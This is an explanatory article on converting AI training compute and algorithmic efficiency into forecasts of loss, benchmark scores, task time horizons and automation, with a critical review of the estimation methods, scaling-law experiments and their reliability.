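# From training compute to AI capability: how effective compute is mapped to benchmark scores, task horizons and automation, and how far the mappings can be trusted

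## What is being mapped to what

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers also have to plan chips and data centers well ahead, so compute is one of the few properties of a model that an outsider can estimate before the model exists. Forecasters therefore often start with compute and convert it, in several steps, into a claim about what AI will be able to do.

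Forecasters first adjust training compute for better algorithms, which gives effective compute. They then convert effective compute into a measure of the model: its pretraining loss (how badly it predicts unseen text), its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), a capability index that pools many benchmarks, or its time horizon (the length of task it can complete). The last quantity in the chain is the automation level, the share of some body of human work that AI can do.

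Most forecasts skip some of the links between effective compute and automation. A 2023 model by the research group Epoch AI mapped effective compute directly to "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. It predicted that such AI would arrive in the year when effective compute passed an estimated requirement. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) first relates effective compute to time horizon, then relies on a guess about how long a horizon AI would need before it could replace an AI company's whole coding staff.

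Policymakers, like forecasters, use training compute as a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Developers can contest the presumption. Export controls on chips rest on a similar idea.

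Companies have begun to look at later links in the chain from compute to automation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to compare developers by pretraining loss and to let the comparison inform shared safety standards. One threshold in the safety policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of capability progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also produces the best-known time-horizon measurements.

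### Training compute and effective compute

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For many language models a rule of thumb gives the total from two figures:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model reads. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the 6.

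The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) come with an annex of worked cases. In one of them, the European Commission takes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/130 of the AI Act's threshold. The counting rule applies to large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved.

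What counts as training compute is partly a matter of convention. For models near the threshold, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples they discarded. They may leave out evaluations and exploratory research. The legal total therefore covers more than pretraining, so a forecaster who uses it in a formula for pretraining loss is confusing total compute with pretraining compute.

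Raw compute also misses a large part of progress, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute folds those savings into one number:

E = A × C

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of training methods relative to a chosen base year, when A equals 1. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the base year, and methods have become 3 times as efficient each year. Then A = 3 × 3 = 9, and the model's effective compute is A × C = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in base-year terms. This figure estimates how much compute the base-year methods would have needed to reach the same performance.

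Forecasters usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In the example, better algorithms add about 0.95 orders of magnitude to the 25 that the chips supplied. Combining the two in this way relies on a strong assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) expresses a model's time horizon as Y = F(A × C), where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is compute, so a tenfold gain has the same effect whether it comes from ten times the chips or from methods ten times as efficient. Researchers dispute how to measure A and C, and whether one value of A can serve for small and large models alike.

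### Loss, benchmark scores and indices

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. At one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which converts the loss into a number of equally likely options, 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

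The measurement depends on the text used, since some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. For its published record, OpenAI uses a fixed portion of its own code, kept out of training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

Forecasters like pretraining loss because it changes smoothly and has no pass mark. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for successful answers or actions, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

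A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions or tasks that the finished model gets right. Any single benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. A capability index addresses this by using results from many benchmarks to estimate a single ability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high number even if it was never tested on easy ones.

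Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that Epoch AI's index first put GPT-5 at 2.7 and now puts it at 150, only because Epoch changed the scale. The ratio between two index scores therefore has no meaning. Lewis's more serious objection is that the size of the gaps between scores depends on the shape of curve the statistician assumed. The index can put models in a sensible order, but it can't establish without that assumption whether a rise from 120 to 130 is the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. This is a difficulty for a policy like Anthropic's, because "twice as fast" has a definite meaning only on a scale where equal steps are equal gains.

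### Time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes measuring capability in a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find it, METR collects software tasks of very different lengths and, for most of them, pays skilled professionals to do the task and times them. It also runs the AI model several times on each task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve slopes down because models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

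A two-hour horizon means that a model has about a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

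### Automation level

An automation level is meaningful only for a defined body of work, such as the coding at one company or all AI research. People use the term for both the share of that work that AI could do and the share it is doing. The second can be much lower than the first while organizations adapt.

Both differ from uplift, which is how much faster people work when they use AI. If AI instantly does the tasks that used to fill half of a programmer's day, the programmer can work at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If those tasks filled 90% of the day, the limit is ten times. The last few percent of automation can therefore speed up work more than all the automation before it.

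Converting a time horizon to an automation level is the least direct step in the chain. METR itself rejects the inference that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs. It measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the task, who are closer to new hires than to colleagues who know the project. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't grade.

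### Why scores have a ceiling and horizons do not

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, but a time horizon has no upper limit because there is always a longer task. The shape of a graph of AI progress therefore depends partly on which measure it plots, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple argument that the same improvement can produce both shapes.

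Suppose a task consists of n steps, and the model has the same small chance ε of ruining the task at each one. Its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that equal to one half and solving for n gives a 50% horizon of about 0.69/ε steps. Here is what happens as the error rate falls tenfold, twice:

| Chance of error per step | Success on a ten-step task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
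| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

Someone watching the ten-step benchmark would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though the horizon keeps growing tenfold. The example is simplified, since a capable agent can notice and fix mistakes in real tasks, but the arithmetic still shows that a flattening benchmark score is poor evidence that ability is levelling off.

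Fogelson and colleagues draw a policy conclusion from this. A leading developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially and a small one whose budget stays fixed both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. On any measure that rises with compute towards a ceiling, the gap between them eventually closes, because both end up near the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the time horizon, the gap can persist or widen. Export controls would therefore only delay a rival where good-enough performance is all that matters, but could hold it back indefinitely where the ability to do longer and harder tasks remains valuable. Which case applies depends on what people want the AI for, and no benchmark measures that.

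METR warned in May 2026 that its horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because its task suite had too few tasks that could test such capable models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Fit, causation and extrapolation

A close fit between time horizon and effective compute, both plotted on logarithmic scales, is weaker evidence for the mapping than it looks. Compute, algorithmic efficiency and time horizons have all grown roughly exponentially, and any two quantities that do so will fall close to a line on such a plot, whether or not one drives the other. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models had grown at nearly the same rate. That finding alone doesn't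 show how much of the growth in horizons came from compute.

Testing whether the mapping holds when compute alone changes requires models that differ in compute but share their methods. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line between log compute and log horizon within each family, with some flattening at the top. They do not treat this as decisive, because it comes from only two families and they inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

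A mapping can pass both tests and still fail beyond the observed range. Researchers can only partly check for this, by withholding some of the data and seeing which curve predicts it best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A steady trend fitted to the earlier years would have predicted too little progress. However, these curves track capability over time rather than against compute, so a bend in one could come from faster growth in compute, better methods, or a change in how compute translates into ability.

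How much each question matters depends on the decision. A forecaster who expects compute and algorithms to keep growing together doesn't need a causal account, as long as the pattern persists. A government that restricts chips does need one, because it is changing compute on purpose, and so does anyone asking what happens if investment slows. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that a slowdown would delay AI reaching a one-month task horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. That estimate is only as credible as the causal link it assumes between compute and task horizon.

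Assumptions about extrapolation can move forecast dates even further. The *AI Futures Model* has a setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this setting alone could shift the model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

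## How training compute and algorithmic efficiency are estimated

AI companies usually keep a model's training compute secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders estimate it from known or guessed details of the model's size, the chips that trained it, or the company's spending. They then attribute to algorithmic efficiency the progress that compute doesn't explain, so an error in the compute estimate causes an error in the efficiency estimate. If a model reached its performance with a quarter of the compute that a forecaster assumed, its methods were four times as efficient as the forecaster thought.

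### Compute from hardware, model size and spending

The hardware method needs a figure for utilization, the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieved. Take 25,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and a utilization of 40%:

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Outsiders rarely know any of these inputs exactly. Doubling the assumed utilization doubles the compute estimate. A wrong guess about the number format can also double it, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

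The other common method estimates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess both. Some estimate P from the memory of the chips that will run the model. For example, a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasons that Anthropic's Mythos probably runs on Google's TPUv7 chips and so might have 10 trillion parameters.

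Even a correct total parameter count would not be enough to estimate training compute, because the formula counts only active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The commenter assumes that about one parameter in eight is active, but in Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, the share is about one in thirty. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 1.25 trillion active parameters at the first ratio and about 330 billion at the second.

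To get the number of tokens, forecasters often assume a fixed ratio r of tokens to active parameters. With D = r × P, the rule becomes:

C ≈ 6 × r × P²

An error in the parameter count is now squared in the compute estimate, so a guess that is 1.5 times too high makes the estimate 2.25 times too high.

Spending is a rougher guide to compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute over time from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They acknowledge that converting dollars into FLOP took guesswork about the chips, their prices and their utilization. The estimates cover experiments as well as training, so they can show how a company's compute grew but not the size of any one training run.

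A training run can cost far less than an AI company spends on compute in a quarter. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 per chip-hour, the 116-day run above would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that amount.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure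 includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed estimates of the compute behind frontier models, revised them in a comment under that post. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started from a pretraining run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. The revised guess is 450 billion and 60. Putting each pair into the formula shows how much the answer moves:

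6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Neither input changed by more than a factor of two, but the estimate fell by a factor of four. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so Nesov had to lower the assumed utilization from 60–70% to perhaps 40% to stay consistent with Anthropic's profit margins. The new figure is still a guess, because McCandlish gave no measurements, only an upper limit that applies to most models. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

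Cutting every estimate for other companies by the same factor would also be a mistake, because McCandlish has no access to their data and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

The disclosure matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for frontier models, as another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. According to 机器之心, Kaplan suggested in the accompanying article that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

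To backslashN, this looks like bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the way economists estimate productivity growth. Economists measure the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain, and researchers measure the growth in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. The researchers' estimate therefore also includes errors in the compute estimates and gains from better data.

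The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each one's size, training tokens, publication date and loss on standard test texts. Leaving out some details, they fitted this formula:

L = a / (P × e^(g×t))^α + b / (D × e^(h×t))^β

L is the loss and t is the number of years since a base year. The constants a, b, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, while g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. Since compute is proportional to P × D, better methods raise effective compute at the rate g + h even if the model and dataset stay the same size.

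The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold, during which time physical compute grew about a million-fold.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the total because their data contained no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Developers had also scaled up and adopted new methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

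Their formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. In reality some have better methods than others, and if those developers also train larger models, the fit can confuse the effect of methods with that of compute. Parker Whitfill argued that this bias could be severe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and gives a calculation by which the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

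Newer estimates mostly use measures of capability in place of loss. Whitfill and colleagues arrived at about 3.5-fold a year from their theory of time horizons and their comparison of model families with fixed methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a capability index. One of its methods picks a level of capability, finds the first model to reach it, and then looks for later models that matched it with less compute. Epoch AI lists the results as 6-fold a year from the main statistical model and 10-fold from these direct comparisons, which ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. (Companies' own loss records, such as the one Cotra and Denain analyzed, offer yet another route to effective compute.)

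Direct comparisons are easy to understand but can give absurd answers when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that is an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

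Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published rates, all implying that costs halve every six to eight months, agree only by coincidence. Two of them concern training efficiency, while the third concerns the cost of running a model of a given quality, which has fallen mainly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

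### Controlled comparisons

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change the method or the data while holding compute fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of representative public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

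At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and switching recipes over the same period reduced it 3.7-fold. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year. That compounds to about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the two separate reductions.

That is well below most estimates from published models. Patel and Han suggest that some innovations help only in larger models or with longer texts, and that many made it possible to use more compute, for example by keeping very large training runs stable, but were never meant to save operations. The data gains could shrink at scale because a small model has little capacity and benefits from careful selection, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

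The NanoGPT speedrun, an even smaller controlled record, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. The best time fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes in early 2025. Because the chips, data and target are all fixed, we can tell that the methods improved without using a statistical model.

That 15-fold gain is not the value of A for the whole industry. The contest measures minutes, so code that makes better use of the chips counts as much as a method that learns from fewer operations. Contestants also tune everything to one small model and one target, so a trick that wins there may not save anything in a run millions of times larger.

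### When the saving depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece. They first trained small models with individual innovations removed. Together, all the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

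They found a possible explanation when they varied model size. They compared the Transformer, the network design that has dominated language modeling since soon after its introduction in 2017, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

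Loss above the minimum that any model could reach was proportional to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is training compute. The factor by which switching to a Transformer reduces the compute needed for the same loss therefore grows in proportion to the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles this factor.

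Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data, after a 2022 study showed that both should grow together. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

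This creates a problem for the formula E = A × C. Suppose a new method saves 2-fold at small scale and 10-fold at large scale:

- To match an old-method run of 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method needs 5 × 10¹⁹, so A = 2.
- To match an old-method run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method needs 10²⁴, so A = 10.

The small and large runs need different values of A. A researcher who measured A = 2 in a small experiment and applied it to the large run would estimate the large run's effective compute at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the true figure. Using A = 10 for the small run would overstate its effective compute fivefold.

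The mistake can also make an effect of scale look like a trend over time. Suppose a developer adopts this method, scales up from the small run to the large one over several years, and invents nothing else. A rises from 2 to 10. Someone who assumes that algorithms improve with time would record fivefold algorithmic progress and forecast more, even if compute were about to stop growing, in which case A would stay at 10.

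The estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to frontier models. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at different scales than tuning Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

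*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the case against a single multiplier as conclusive and gives an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, C) × C

Under this formula, once A reaches C, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. But the same work also offers another interpretation of the evidence, which is that researchers may have found methods that favor large scale because they were scaling up. If so, they might find other kinds of improvement once compute stopped growing, and a forecast that ties algorithmic progress tightly to compute would be too pessimistic.

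Recent experience gives some support to that possibility. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Anthropic's disclosure also supports it somewhat, although it doesn't show which improvements were responsible.

The table puts the main estimates on a yearly basis. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others come from changing an assumption.

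| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of 231 published models | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with later data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons and compute | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability index | 6× | 2–50× across model families |
| Epoch AI | Judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
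| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× if the exponent gap changes by 25% |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, not extrapolated | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The narrow ranges in the bottom rows reflect uncertainty within one experimental setup. They leave out most of the uncertainty about whether the result applies to frontier models, so their narrowness is not a reason to prefer those rows.

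### What effective compute leaves out

A value of A fitted to pretraining loss excludes gains from reinforcement learning. Estimates based on benchmarks capture some of these gains, but companies publish so little about their post-training compute that no one can fit a reliable trend. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal figure of 3-fold a year for post-training improvements, without explaining where it came from. Compute totals can also leave out reinforcement learning. If one company's total includes it and another's covers only pretraining, dividing capability by compute makes the second company look more efficient than it is.

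Estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency leave out inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer. Early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. But part of that gain came from generating much longer answers, which made each use cost more. A forecaster who records only training compute would attribute the whole gain to better algorithms. Comparing models at a fixed amount of inference compute would help separate the two sources, although developers can also use inference to improve training, by saving a model's successful answers and training the next model on them.

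Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar accounting problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, while using 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT looks about 33 times as efficient as BERT if only its own training is counted, but training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation saves compute for a company that already has the large model, but it doesn't help anyone train the first model at a new level of capability.

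Data quality is harder to classify. Nearly every estimate of A includes it because a better-filtered dataset reduces the compute needed for a given score, though many people would not call such a dataset an algorithm. How much it helps depends on the test. Patel and Han found that the Pile, which includes code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit, on benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On a test of programming or law, the ranking might well have been reversed, and switching from OpenWebText to the Pile would have counted as algorithmic progress.

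## Controlled training experiments: from compute to loss to benchmark scores

Patel and Han held compute fixed and changed the data and methods. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers do the reverse. A single team trains a family of models with the same data and recipe and varies only the compute, so A stays constant and any difference between the models comes from C. This gives the strongest evidence of any design that compute causes the improvement, but it is expensive, so most of the models are small and researchers have to extrapolate to the large ones.

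### The formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

As before, P and D are the parameter and token counts. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text is not always predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss and are the penalties for a limited number of parameters and a limited number of training tokens.

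With a given amount of compute, a developer can build a larger model or give a smaller one more text. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute on a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

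Chinchilla's total loss is 3% lower than Gopher's, but its reducible loss is 19% lower, and it did better on a wide range of benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion as their compute budgets grow.

If a developer always splits the budget in the best way, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows:

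reducible loss ∝ C^(−α), where α = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the reducible loss by about 30%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute.

### How well loss extrapolates

The Marin project registered an advance forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its open Delphi family, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in the family, the forecast used 300 times less compute than that training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

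Most of the loss is irreducible, so an error looks smaller as a share of total loss than as a share of the part that compute can change. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, about a sixth of such a model's loss would be reducible, so an error of 0.2% of the total is about 1.2% of the reducible part. That is still very accurate, equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 8%.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Many developers followed this advice and trained their large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed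 to.

The learning rate is one of several hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much the choice matters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. A law appeared with 64 combinations but was accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If a team tunes all its models equally lightly, the small ones will therefore tend to look worse than they are. This steepens the fitted curve and makes forecasts for large models too optimistic.

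Even with thorough tuning, the irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small models. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues repeated their fit on different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but implied very different irreducible losses. For Chinchilla, an error of 0.05 in the irreducible loss would change the estimated reducible loss by a fifth, as much as a fourfold change in compute would. This is a problem when converting a loss back into effective compute.

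The shape of the curve may also be slightly wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula did worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that their smallest and largest models implied somewhat different trends, but left this for later work.

### Two-step prediction

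To forecast a benchmark score, researchers often fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy, then chain the two. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using three public datasets. Many of the models were trained on far more text than was optimal for their size. Developers often train models this way because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

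For loss, the method worked well. From runs that took about 300 times less compute, Gadre and colleagues predicted the losses of two larger models to within 0.7%. For accuracy, they used a second formula:

error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

The error is the share of questions the model gets wrong, ε is close to the error of random guessing, and k and γ are fitted constants. When the loss is high, the last term is tiny and the model does little better than guessing. As the loss falls, the term grows and the error drops.

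The second step took more compute, because Gadre and colleagues had to add a model with 1.4 billion parameters to the fit. The largest model then used only 20 times as much compute as the runs behind the forecast. They predicted the largest model's average error on 17 tasks to within 3% for all three datasets, and to within 0.05% for one of them. Without the added model, that 0.05% prediction was off by 10.6%, so the best result was partly luck.

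Single tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage, the forecasts were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the dataset. An average is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. The 17 tasks were also favorable, since Gadre and colleagues had picked tasks on which a small model already beat guessing by at least ten points. But their forecasts of the average over all 46 tasks were also within 3%.

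Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined each of those 46 tasks. As loss fell, accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it was very noisy, had no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

A smooth curve that is flat and then steep still counts as irregular here, because it is hard to extrapolate. The 39% is therefore not a general success rate for scaling laws. The results also changed with the experimental setup. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved cleanly in data from another team, which gave its models more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second team's data, because that team's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

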